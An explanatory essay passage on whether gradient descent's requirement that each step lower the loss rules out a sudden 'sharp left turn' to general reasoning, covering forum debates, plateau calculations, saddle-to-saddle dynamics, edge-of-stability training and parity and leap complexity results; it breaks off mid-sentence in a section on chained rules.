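# Does the need for useful intermediate steps rule out a sudden jump to general reasoning?

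## The argument and what "sudden" could mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure then changes them in small steps to make the network's outputs less wrong. The standard procedure is gradient descent, and nearly all current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are trained with some version of it.

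Gradient descent changes a network only in directions that help immediately. Some people find this reassuring because they conclude that general reasoning could not appear suddenly. General reasoning here means a procedure that, once present, solves problems in many domains without separate training for each. They argue that training would have to build this ability through intermediate stages, each useful in some way, and that observers would see those stages. Others accept the fact about gradient descent but reject the conclusion.

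People who discuss AI risk often call the feared jump a "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope, who argues against the idea in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, summarises it as the claim that training creates some inner process distinct from gradient descent, which then gains abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them. How much warning developers would get depends partly on whether useful intermediate steps have to come first and whether anyone could notice them.

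### What one training step does

The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. For example, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The curve that researchers usually plot shows the aggregate loss, which is the average over all training examples.

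It helps to picture the weights as a position on a landscape and the loss as the height of the ground there. At any position each weight has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little and every other weight stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. One step of gradient descent moves every weight at the same time, each against its own slope:

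new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The symbol η (eta) stands for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, the change in loss is roughly each weight's slope times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights. Since each weight moved by −η times its slope, the sum comes to

change in loss ≈ −η × (length of the gradient)²

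where the squared length is the sum of the squares of all the slopes. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the loss falls unless every slope is zero.

A network with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)² shows how good the approximation is. At w = 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.2, and the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. It actually falls by 0.76, to 3.24. With a learning rate of 1.2, the weight would overshoot the minimum and reach 5.8, and the loss would rise to 7.84, so the steps have to be small.

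*Gradient descent and descent lemmas* (Farina, 2025) proves an exact version. The proof assumes a limit, K, on how fast the slopes can change from place to place. The loss after a step is then at most the first-order estimate plus K/2 times the squared length of the step. For a gradient descent step with learning rate η, this means the loss falls by at least η(1 − Kη/2) times the squared length of the gradient. If η is at most 1/K, the fall is at least η/2 times that squared length. The proof does not require the loss landscape to be shaped like a single bowl, which matters because the landscapes of neural networks are not.

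The size of the guaranteed fall depends on the slope. Where the slope is tiny, so is the guaranteed fall, even far from the lowest point. Farina gives the example of a function whose slope is tiny everywhere, though a point on it can lie arbitrarily far above the lowest value.

Real training differs somewhat from this picture. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so engineers estimate it from a small random sample, and a single step can therefore raise the aggregate loss by chance. Many also use weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Training then lowers a combination of the loss and the size of the weights, so it can favour a change that doesn't reduce the loss if the change makes the weights smaller. Even with these differences, the method still relies only on the effects of small changes to the current weights.

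### The argument in four premises

Stated carefully, the case for gradual acquisition runs as follows.

1. A weight moves only where the loss has a slope, and it then moves in the downhill direction.
2. So gradient descent can build a structure only through stages that each lower the loss. This is the incremental-usefulness requirement.
3. A general reasoning procedure has many parts that must work together, and so it needs many stages.
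4. Those stages are visible to people watching the training, spread out over time, and partly capable, meaning that a half-built reasoner already reasons somewhat.

Therefore training acquires general reasoning gradually.

The first premise nearly restates the update rule. The second follows from it if a "stage" is the network's state after one more step. In the third premise, a stage sounds more like a finished component, which is a much larger unit, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these two meanings. The second premise also leaves open why a stage lowers the loss. A component might form because it helps with spelling or arithmetic and only later become part of something else, and this would still satisfy the requirement.

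The third premise is an assumption about what reasoning involves. It seems a plausible one, and people on both sides generally grant it.

### Two disputes over the second premise

Online forums have hosted much of this debate, and two exchanges there show where people part ways over the requirement itself.

In a discussion of whether language models could come to contain a mesa-optimizer, a mostly hopeful participant raised a consideration against their own side. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term for a learned algorithm that is itself an optimiser. The participant argued that natural selection changes one thing at a time, and each change has to be useful "in its own right" to spread. Gradient descent changes many weights per update, so it could build algorithms that need several computational steps before they become useful at all, which evolution could not. Another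 participant asked in reply, "doesn't gradient descent also demand that each weight update is beneficial?" The same commenter added that this requirement applies at a much finer grain than in evolution, but then became less sure because of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples.

The formula for one step mostly supports the second speaker. The squared length of the gradient is a sum with one term for each weight, so to a first approximation every weight's own movement lowers the loss, given the other weights' current values. Moving all the weights together therefore does not add useless changes to the useful ones. But the first speaker was partly right, because any slope counts as useful here, however slight, and a million weights can each contribute an improvement far too small for anyone to recognise as a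 working part. The slope on one weight also depends on the values of the others. If two components are only useful together, the slope on each is almost zero while the other is weak, and increases as the other grows.

The other exchange took place under Pope's (2022) post *Hypothesis*, which proposed that gradient descent favours general circuits. A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Suppose a network has memorised two examples using two separate circuits. Training strengthens each circuit only when its own example comes up, and training on other examples weakens it in between. A single circuit that handles both examples is strengthened twice as often, so it should eventually dominate. Pope expected this to repeat at many levels, with shallow circuits merging into slightly more general ones and those merging further, though he said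 he had not confirmed it by experiment.

A commenter with a background in chip design doubted that such mergers could always happen in small steps. Many metals never form one large crystal, even when that would lower their energy, because the atoms would first have to pass through higher-energy arrangements. Algorithms might be similar. One way to build a multiplier is to add up partial results, as in long multiplication. Another is the Karatsuba method, which splits each number in half and uses three smaller multiplications instead of the obvious four. The commenter saw no way to get gradually from one to the other "without passing through an intermediate state of higher loss".

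The reply was that a network is stuck only if every slope is zero at once, which should be rare in a model with very many weights: "There will almost always be at least one direction to move in" that weakens the shallow circuit while strengthening the general one. Even a point where all the slopes are zero may be a saddle point, where some direction still leads downhill. The chip designer objected that this statistical argument works for independent weights, but training makes the weights depend on each other. The designer's example was a one-megabyte memory chip, which has millions of connections and gets worse if any one of them is changed.

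To illustrate a smooth path, the defender then imagined a network large enough to hold both multipliers. Its output would be a blend, with a share *a* from the cascade and a share 1 − *a* from Karatsuba, and *a* could fall gradually from one to zero. The defender conceded that a network was unlikely to develop both algorithms at the same time. The chip designer pointed out that this would discard one of two existing algorithms, not turn one into the other. Neither mentioned that if both multipliers are always right, every blend of them is right too, so the loss is the same along the whole path. The path has no barrier, but it also has no slope, so plain gradient descent would not move the network along it. Something else would have to do so, such as weight decay or a small difference in accuracy.

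If the chip designer is right, the network would keep its shallow circuits and never develop general reasoning, which would not support the view that it arrives gradually. If the defender is right, a downhill path to general reasoning exists, but that does not establish how long the network would take to follow it.

### The fourth premise and the replies to it

The replies that matter most to the question dispute the fourth premise and leave the first three unchallenged. The fourth adds that the stages are spread over time, visible, and partly capable. None of these claims follows from the update rule.

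The improvement within each stage can be quick. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* mathematically analyzes a simplified version of the network design behind language models. In that analysis, the loss stays on a plateau for most of each stage and then falls quickly.

Averaging can also hide the stages. The plotted loss is an average over everything the network trains on, so steady progress on one skill may not noticeably change the curve.

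Finally, each stage can be trivial while the combination changes what the system can do. A long chain of reasoning fails if any link fails, so a network may gradually improve at every link for a long time and finish almost no chains before it begins to finish most of them.

These replies are independent. Someone might accept that the stages take a long time and show up clearly in the loss, and still hold that none of them resembles a weak general reasoner.

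### Four meanings of "sudden"

People who disagree about whether general reasoning could arrive suddenly often mean different things by "sudden". For example, if a new ability takes shape over 20,000 steps of a one-million-step training run, whether that is sudden depends on which of four meanings is intended.

In the strictest sense, "sudden" means that there are no intermediate stages, so the procedure is absent at one step and complete at the next. That is plainly false of the imagined run, which has 20,000 states in between. Settling the matter for a real network requires looking inside its checkpoints, the copies saved at different moments in training. Rohin Shah, whose account of grokking differed from Pope's, raised a weaker version of this idea in the discussion of Pope's post. He thought that most networks probably combine shallow circuits bit by bit, which produces smooth loss curves,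 but that very simple mathematical tasks might have only two solutions, so that a network has to go directly from memorising to "the true answer". On that account the network still passes through many states on the way, but none of them is a slightly better solution than memorising.

"Sudden" can also mean that the change takes few training steps compared with the whole run. The 20,000 steps are 2% of the million, which most people would call quick. But researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the later part of the run. On an axis from 1 to 100,000, the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000 takes up a fifth of the width but covers nine tenths of the training. Pope made this objection to Shah's description of grokking as a rapid switch, calling the speed an illusion of the axis. Shah agreed that he had simplified too much, though he still found the speed striking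 given how small the slopes are by that point. The measured length also depends on when the change is taken to begin. In a small experiment that Tom Lieberum ran during the same discussion, Shah put the length at about 1,000 steps, then noted that it could reasonably be 2,500, because accuracy on unseen examples had been rising slowly long before.

A change can also be called sudden if it isn't visible in the aggregate loss. Suppose the new ability matters for one token in every ten thousand, and the loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 1. This very large improvement in the skill lowers the aggregate loss by only 0.0003. The loss curve would look much the same whether the change took two hundred training steps or two hundred thousand. Suddenness in this sense depends partly on what is measured. It might disappear with a measurement restricted to the relevant tokens, or with a progress measure,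 which is a quantity computed from the network that rises steadily while the plotted curve stays flat.

In the last sense, a change is sudden if one checkpoint or released model fails at a whole range of tasks and the next one solves them. If the engineers in the imagined run save a copy every 50,000 steps, the change may fall between two copies. Combination effects can also produce such a jump. If errors are independent, a system that gets each link right 80% of the time completes a chain of twenty links about 1% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 98% per link raises that to about two thirds. Released models are further apart than checkpoints and usually differ in size, data and training method too, so a jump between two releases need not reflect any fast change within a single run. Still, this meaning is the closest to what users and governments would experience and to what the AI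 safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued about.

The conclusion that acquisition is "gradual" can be read in the same four ways. Showing that intermediate stages exist does not show that they take long, that they are visible in the loss curve, or that successive models will differ only a little.

### What both sides assume

Both sides assume that there is a compact general reasoning procedure for a network to acquire, meaning a fairly small mechanism used to reason in many domains. This assumption is itself disputed.

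Several writers think gradient descent tends toward less general solutions. According to *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, once training has found a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one, so the expected result is a combination of shallow circuits. In the discussion around *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one participant contrasts the very general learning ability that natural selection gave the human brain with the shallower solutions that gradient descent tends to produce. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the more specific argument that training will find search procedures (ones that evaluate many candidates and return the best) because they are short to describe. It objects that modern training does not strongly favor short descriptions and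 that a network has only a fixed amount of computation to spend on each output, so brevity gives a search procedure much less of an advantage than the argument requires.

Pope's merging hypothesis gives the other side some support, since it points towards generality. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a related mechanism for language models, in which many examples push the weights in the same direction and so produce a shared solution that generalises. They report that this helps to explain how circuits emerge. Their work is evidence that gradient descent finds some general circuits, but it falls far short of showing that gradient descent finds one that reasons about everything.

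If no compact procedure exists, language models may still become extremely capable by accumulating shallow circuits, and new releases may still surprise people. But there would be no single procedure that could arrive quickly or slowly. The argument from useful intermediate steps is therefore about how such a procedure would arrive if it exists and gradient descent can reach it.

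## Theory: how steps that always lower the loss can still produce a fast change

A small calculation can test whether training that improves at every instant must also improve at an even pace. Imagine a system whose output is the product of n adjustable numbers, which stand for parts that are useful only together. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

loss = ½ × (1 − product)²

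If one part is close to zero, the output is close to zero however good the other parts are. Every part starts at 0.01.

### A product of parts

With three parts, w₁, w₂ and w₃, nudging w₁ changes the product by the size of the nudge times w₂ × w₃. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is therefore −(1 − product) × w₂ × w₃, and gradient descent moves w₁ against that slope. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, then

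rate of change of w₁ = (1 − product) × w₂ × w₃

and the same holds for the other two parts. Each part grows at a speed that the others set, so three weak parts hold each other back. Parts that start equal stay equal, which leaves a single equation for any number of parts:

rate of change of w = (1 − wⁿ) × wⁿ⁻¹

One unit of time here equals 1/η training steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

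For one part, integrating this equation gives a time of ln[(1 − start) ÷ (1 − end)]. For two parts, the product p grows at the rate 2p(1 − p), so the time is ½ ln[end × (1 − start) ÷ (start × (1 − end))]. For three parts, the factor (1 − product) stays close to 1 early on, so w grows at roughly the rate w², and 1/w falls by about one per unit of time. The product reaches 0.1 when 1/w has fallen from 100 to about 2.2, which takes about 98 units.

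| Parts | Product at the start | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Further time until it reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 98 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 4,999 | 1.8 |

Adding parts makes the wait much longer and hardly affects the rise that follows.

The loss falls at every instant in all four cases, because its rate of fall is the sum of the squared slopes. With three parts, that rate is 0.00000003 per unit of time at the start and about 0.32 at its peak, roughly ten million times higher. After 90 units, each part has grown from 0.01 to 0.1, but their product is only 0.001 and the loss has dropped by about 0.2%. Between times 98 and 100, the loss falls from 0.405 to 0.005, so 80% of the improvement happens in about 2% of the training time.

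This run meets the incremental-usefulness requirement at every moment, yet the change is sudden in that it takes a small fraction of the run's steps. It is not sudden in the strictest sense, because the parts pass through every value between 0.01 and 1.

The long wait depends on all the parts being weak at once. Suppose two of the three parts have already grown to 1 because they are useful for something else. The remaining part then has a slope close to 1 from the beginning, and the product reaches 0.1 in about 0.1 units of time. A reasoning procedure that training assembled from existing components might therefore appear quickly, without a long plateau first. We can't tell from this example which case resembles a language model, because nobody knows how many weak factors such a procedure would have.

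### Measuring progress during the plateau

The same run can look gradual if someone plots a different quantity. With two parts, the natural logarithm of the product rises at the rate 2(1 − product), which stays close to 2 while the product is small.

| Time | Product | Logarithm of the product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.4999 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | −7.2 | 0.4993 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | −5.2 | 0.4946 |
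| 3 | 0.0388 | −3.2 | 0.4620 |

A plot of the loss alone would show almost no change for the first two units. The logarithm rises by about 2 in each of those units, so it works as a progress measure, and one could extend its line to predict roughly when the loss would fall.

With three parts, the logarithm is a less steady measure of progress. Halfway through the 98-unit wait, it has made less than a fifth of the change it will make by the end. Instead, 1/w moves steadily, starting at 100 and falling by about one per unit of time. We can derive both measures because we know the equation that governs the parts. An engineer training a language model has no such equation, so a steady measure may exist without anyone knowing in advance what to compute.

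### Saddle points and why a faint start is enough

A system never learns anything if two or more of its parts start at exactly zero. The slope on each part is proportional to the product of the others, which always includes at least one zero, so every slope is zero. If only one part starts at zero, the others give it a slope and it starts to grow.

With two parts, the point where both are zero is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving both parts to the same small value x lowers the loss to ½(1 − x²)², while moving them to x and −x raises it to ½(1 + x²)². With three or more parts, the loss is even flatter around zero because its curvature there is zero in every direction. This is why the wait in the table becomes so much longer between two parts and three.

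Engineers give networks random initial weights, so training doesn't start exactly at such a point. Some combinations of those weights happen to compute a very weak version of something useful, like the starting value of 0.01 in the example, and training amplifies it. The weak version contributes almost nothing to the output at first, but it gives the loss a slope with respect to the other parts of the network, so training can adjust them.

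Some starting points lead into a saddle. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives the example of the loss (w₁w₂ + 1)², which is lowest when w₁w₂ = −1. If the two weights start at the same positive value, they shrink together towards the saddle at zero and never escape it. Random starting weights are almost never exactly equal, so one weight eventually changes sign and learning resumes.

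Shamir proves that for a product of k numbers with standard random starting values, the number of steps needed to reach a target value can grow exponentially with k. When the starting values are close to 1 and the target is negative, all the numbers first shrink. Their product soon becomes tiny, which makes every slope tiny too, and progress almost stops until one of the numbers crosses zero. Experiments suggested that the same slowdown can occur with 25-by-25 matrices in place of single numbers. Shamir notes that this does not prove gradient methods fail on deep linear networks in general.

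If a plateau is long enough, training can end before the model leaves it. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that training stops when the computing budget runs out, and the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then. A model trained for somewhat longer could therefore have an ability that one trained for less time lacks completely, even though the relevant parts were growing in both.

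### From single numbers to networks

The equation for two parts also describes a real, if simple, class of neural network. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Stacking such layers adds no power, since one table could do the work of all of them, but training still produces plateaus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed why by splitting the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s. For uncorrelated inputs and suitably arranged starting weights, the patterns do not interfere with each other. In a network with two layers of weights, each pattern then follows

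rate of change of a = b × (s − ab)

where a and b are its weights in the two layers, and b follows the mirror-image equation. This is the two-part example with a target of s instead of 1. Starting from a small value u₀, the product ab at time t is

s × e^(2st) ÷ (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

which is an S-shaped curve. Strong patterns rise sooner than weak ones. If three patterns have strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and all start at 0.0001, they are half learned at times 4.6, 8.5 and 15.6. The overall loss then falls in a series of steps.

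Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations of a linear network that started from ordinary small random weights, and of a nonlinear network whose units apply an S-shaped function to their inputs. The exact solution approximated both reasonably well, though they warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. Earlier work that they cite had shown that, for a linear network with two layers of weights, every point where the slope of the loss is zero is either a best solution or a saddle, so there are no bad valleys to get trapped in.

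Another of their results limits what one can conclude from the table above. They trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers to classify handwritten digits, giving the whole chain of layers the same starting strength at every depth and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The learning time levelled off as the depth grew. The product example shows the same effect. If the product starts at 0.01 however many parts there are, it takes 0.1 units of time to reach 0.1 with one part, 1.2 with two, 2.6 with three and 3.5 with four. An extreme plateau therefore comes from a very weak starting signal through the whole chain, not from depth alone, and engineers can change that signal by choosing the initial weights differently.

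*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that the learning curve can approach a series of sudden steps. In these networks, each input has its own coefficient, which is the product of two weights. As the starting scale α shrinks towards zero, the waits between steps grow in proportion to ln(1/α). If time is measured in units of ln(1/α), the learning curve is piecewise constant in this limit. The network stays at one saddle, jumps to another with a lower loss, and repeats this until it fits the data. At each saddle, some coefficients are zero and the others minimise the loss given those zeros.

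The jumps become instantaneous only as the starting scale approaches zero, and the path is continuous for any real starting scale. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the wait near a saddle grows like the logarithm of one over the starting size, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time. During the wait, the network's predictions appear unchanged, although the next pattern is already growing. Because logarithms grow slowly, both parts in the two-part example would have to start at about 10⁻⁴⁷ for the rise to take up only 2% of the total time, as it does with three parts. Two parts that need each other will therefore produce a noticeable plateau from ordinary starting weights, but not an extreme one.

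A useful intermediate stage need not be a weaker version of the final solution, which bears directly on the claim that the intermediate stages must be partly capable. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's cases, the data come from a rule with two coefficients, the first of which is −0.2. The network starts by learning +0.2 for it, because that fits best while its second coefficient is still zero. It then drops the first coefficient to zero as it learns the second, and only later relearns the first with the correct sign. Every stage lowers the loss, even though the earliest has the wrong sign for the first coefficient.

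Real networks are nonlinear, and the theory covers less of their training. Rawal and DeWeese analyse the first escape from the saddle in deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. They start some layers at a small scale ε and leave the rest at normal size. With one small layer, the escape time hardly depends on ε. With two it grows like ln(1/ε), and with r ≥ 3 small layers it grows like 1/ε^(r−2). The table follows the same pattern, since starting three parts at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would make the wait about ten times longer. The normal-size layers change the time only by a constant factor, however many there are, just as parts that had already grown to 1 did not delay the product's growth.

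Rawal and DeWeese checked the formula in simulations with one to six small layers. In each case, they set the formula's unknown constant using one starting scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other scales. They also found that when the network has a single output and the target contains several features, the features leave the first saddle together rather than one after another. The analysis assumes that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, which gives the network a signal to follow from the start. Research on leap complexity, which concerns how many features a network must find at once, deals with targets that lack such a signal.

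Other work suggests that the pattern extends beyond these cases. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers one framework for several designs, including the attention-based kind behind language models. In its account, networks progress from solutions that need few units to solutions that need more. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin and Simon, 2025) describes two-layer networks that start with small weights. During a plateau, units slowly turn towards useful directions while barely affecting the output. They then grow rapidly, and the loss drops.

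These results rely on small starting weights, and many cover only part of training. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have not yet established that this saddle-to-saddle behaviour continues throughout training, especially for deeper networks. The theory therefore proves that a fast change can occur when every step lowers the loss, but not that a large language model will go through one on its way to general reasoning.

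### Changing many weights at once

In the product example, all the parts also grow at the same time, which some people see as the main advantage of gradient descent over evolution. In a thought experiment discussed among AI safety researchers, a network contains two identical submodules and a component that compares their outputs. The component passes the value on if the outputs agree and ruins the result if they differ. Random mutation would almost never alter both submodules in the same way, so nearly every mutation to either would be harmful. Gradient descent can change both together, because the direction of steepest improvement includes changes to both.

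If the comparison were literally all-or-nothing, the loss would have a cliff and no well-defined slope, so it is better to imagine a steep but smooth penalty. Let the submodules have outputs a and b, let the network output their average, and let the loss be

½ × (1 − average)² + 100 × (a − b)²

When both outputs are 0.5, the loss is 0.125. A mutation that raises only a to 0.51 increases the loss to about 0.1325, while raising both to 0.51 reduces it to about 0.120. The penalty has zero slope where the outputs are equal, so only the pull towards 1 affects the gradient descent step. That pull is equal on both submodules, so their outputs rise together.

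The example is consistent with the earlier point that each weight's own movement has to help. Raising *a* alone by 0.001 instead of 0.01 would also reduce the loss slightly, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the difference and the benefit only in proportion to it. Mutation fails here because it makes a large change to one submodule and leaves the other alone. Gradient descent makes tiny changes to both and keeps them matched, so over many steps it can change both a lot without incurring the penalty.

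### When the loss rises

Everything so far has treated training as continuous and exact. In practice, the claim that every step lowers the loss is only approximately true. One reason is the sampling noise mentioned earlier. Another is momentum, which many training methods use to make each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. With momentum, a weight can keep moving in the same direction for a while after its slope has reversed, like a ball that rolls past the bottom of a bowl.

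The learning rate can make the loss rise even without noise or momentum. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step if the curvature is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The earlier example, (w − 3)², has a curvature of 2, so its limit is a learning rate of 1, which the rate of 1.2 exceeded.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the loss can rise during training. They trained networks on all the data at each step, which removes sampling noise, and measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. The curvature tended to rise until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature passed the threshold of 200, and about 215 steps later the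 loss spiked. The loss then went back to falling, with further short rises. A small enough learning rate avoided these rises, but in one comparison it needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

The product of parts behaves like this too. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied the loss in the table's last row, with four numbers and a target product of 1. The numbers started as two unequal pairs, and the learning rates were large. Near the end of training, the product alternates between above 1 and below 1 from one step to the next, and the swings shrink until training settles at a solution whose curvature is just under the threshold.

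The current explanation of these rises gives limited support to the idea that a network can pass through a state of higher loss to reach a better algorithm, which the chip designer thought impossible. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, explains that when the weights swing back and forth across a narrow valley, the swings themselves push the weights towards places where the valley is wider, which makes the swings die down. The loss can then be split into the loss along a smooth underlying path, which always falls, and an extra amount from the swings around that path. The derivation isn't rigorous, but its numerical predictions match real networks well.

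On this account, most of the temporary rises in the loss come from the network bouncing between the valley's walls as it continues downhill. Noise, momentum or a large step may still carry a network over a small bump by chance. But none of these provides information about a better solution beyond a wide barrier, so they loosen the requirement that intermediate steps be useful without removing it.

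## Theory: which procedures have useful intermediate stages

In the product example, every part started with a faint slope that training amplified, so progress came after a long wait. For some other targets, the slope is so faint that no realistic amount of training would get a network started. Theorists have identified these targets for a few simple kinds of task, and their results show what happens when useful stages are missing.

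### Parity

In the parity problem, a network receives many rows of d random bits, each labeled with its parity, and has to learn to predict the parity of new rows. A row's parity is whether an even or odd number of its bits are set among k secretly chosen positions, which are the same for every row. If an unset bit is written as +1 and a set bit as −1, the parity is the product of the chosen bits, which is +1 for even and −1 for odd.

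Knowing some of the chosen bits gives no help. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃. Someone who knows the values of x₁ and x₂ still can't beat a coin toss, because x₃ is equally likely to keep their product or flip it. Now suppose a network has found the first two bits and outputs c × x₁x₂ for some number c. Its average loss is

½ × average of (x₁x₂x₃ − c × x₁x₂)² = ½ × (1 + c²)

which is lowest when c is zero. The network has found two of the three bits, and using them only makes the loss worse.

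A learner that tries out sets of bits also gets no sign when it is close to the correct one. Multiplying the parities of two different sets gives the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them, which averages to zero over random rows, as *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) explains. If the correct set is {1, 2, 3}, its parity therefore has zero correlation with the parity of {1, 2, 4} and with that of {7, 8, 9}.

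An ordinary network has a slope on this task, similar to the one in the product example. With 100 input bits, the usual random starting weights are around 0.1. Part of what a nonlinear unit computes is proportional to w₁w₂w₃ × x₁x₂x₃, where the w's are its weights on the three bits. The slope on w₁ is then about w₂ × w₃, or 0.01. But the estimate from a single example is off by around 1, and averaging over N examples reduces the error to about 1/√N, so detecting the slope takes about 10,000 examples. With ten chosen bits, the slope is about 10⁻⁹ and the number of examples rises to about 10¹⁸. Such a target still technically satisfies the incremental-usefulness requirement, since small movements in the right direction lower the exact loss, but the improvement is far smaller than the sampling noise.

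### Learning from averages

Theorists generalise this argument with statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for the average of some quantity over the data, and the answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. Gradient descent learns in roughly this way, because a gradient is an average over examples and training only estimates it. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no learner limited to such queries can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown set of bits.

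Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with any one suitably scaled query add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, a query can therefore detect at most 10,000 of the possible sets. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, so checking them all would take more than a billion queries.

The rows do contain the answer. Each one is an equation about which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, would find the set from little more than 100 rows. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, also cite earlier work in which a highly artificial network learned parities by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample. So the difficulty comes from ordinary networks and ordinary training. They add that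 statistical-query theory allows for the worst possible errors, while sampling noise is random, so the theory sometimes overstates the difficulty of real training.

For this reason, they analyse stochastic gradient descent directly. When the noise far exceeds the true slope, the weights wander almost at random. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the relevant one, so the slope stays tiny and the wandering continues. One of their theorems covers wave-shaped targets, which extend parity from bits to continuous inputs. With bell-curve inputs and a small learning rate, the loss of a two-layer network barely changes for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of d. This holds even if the network's units have the same wave shape as the target.

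### The leap of a function

Most targets are easier than a long parity because some of their parts are useful alone. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure of this called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of variables and add the terms one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, in the order that makes this number smallest.

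The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one new variable. The network can learn x₁ first because x₁ correlates with the answer. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear gradient towards x₂, and the last term then does the same for x₃. The function x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap of 3 because the network must find all three variables at once.

Abbe and his coauthors conjecture that an ordinary network that trains on a fresh example at each step needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, where d is the number of inputs. The computation per step is proportional to d, so the total time would be about d^max(leap, 2). The table gives the values for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

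| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |

Adding a three-variable term to the six-variable product makes the target more complicated but cuts the conjectured time by a factor of a million.

They prove a narrower result. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with smooth units and bell-curve inputs. The target is a sum of nested terms, each containing the previous one and requiring a leap of at least two from it. They also modify the training by finishing the first layer before starting the second and adding an operation that stops the weights from growing too large. Under these conditions, the number of steps grows with d as the conjecture predicts. They prove that the loss then becomes small, but only for some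 of these targets. The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows, and it excludes a negligible set of exceptional targets.

They also prove that methods that learn only from noisy correlations between the answers and functions of the inputs need at least about d^leap queries when the inputs are bits, and d^(leap/2) when the inputs follow a bell curve. These bounds do not formally apply to stochastic gradient descent that uses one example at a time, though the bound for bits matches the time that method is conjectured to take.

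Another of their results suggests that a half-built procedure can have almost no capability. Suppose the target is a single product, and training of the first layer stops somewhat early, by a factor that grows only with powers of log d. In a narrow network, no choice of second-layer weights then does noticeably better than ignoring the inputs.

Simulations with unmodified training show the same plateaus and drops. In one run with d = 100 input bits, the target had four nested terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps. The next two terms add four variables each and took roughly d³ steps each, while the last adds five and took roughly d⁴.

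A target with a leap of 1 may still be hard to learn when many variables are relevant. Abbe and his coauthors describe a target whose simple terms reveal which variables matter, but which also includes the parity of many of them. The network would quickly find the variables but might then be unable to fit the parity.

### Chains of steps

The leap concerns which inputs matter, while reasoning usually involves carrying out steps in order. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task that involves such steps. The network is given one of N objects and has to name the object reached by following a series of rules. Each rule sends every object to some object, and never sends two objects to the same one. The series alternates between k hidden rules, which stay the same in every example, and k rules stated in the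 input.

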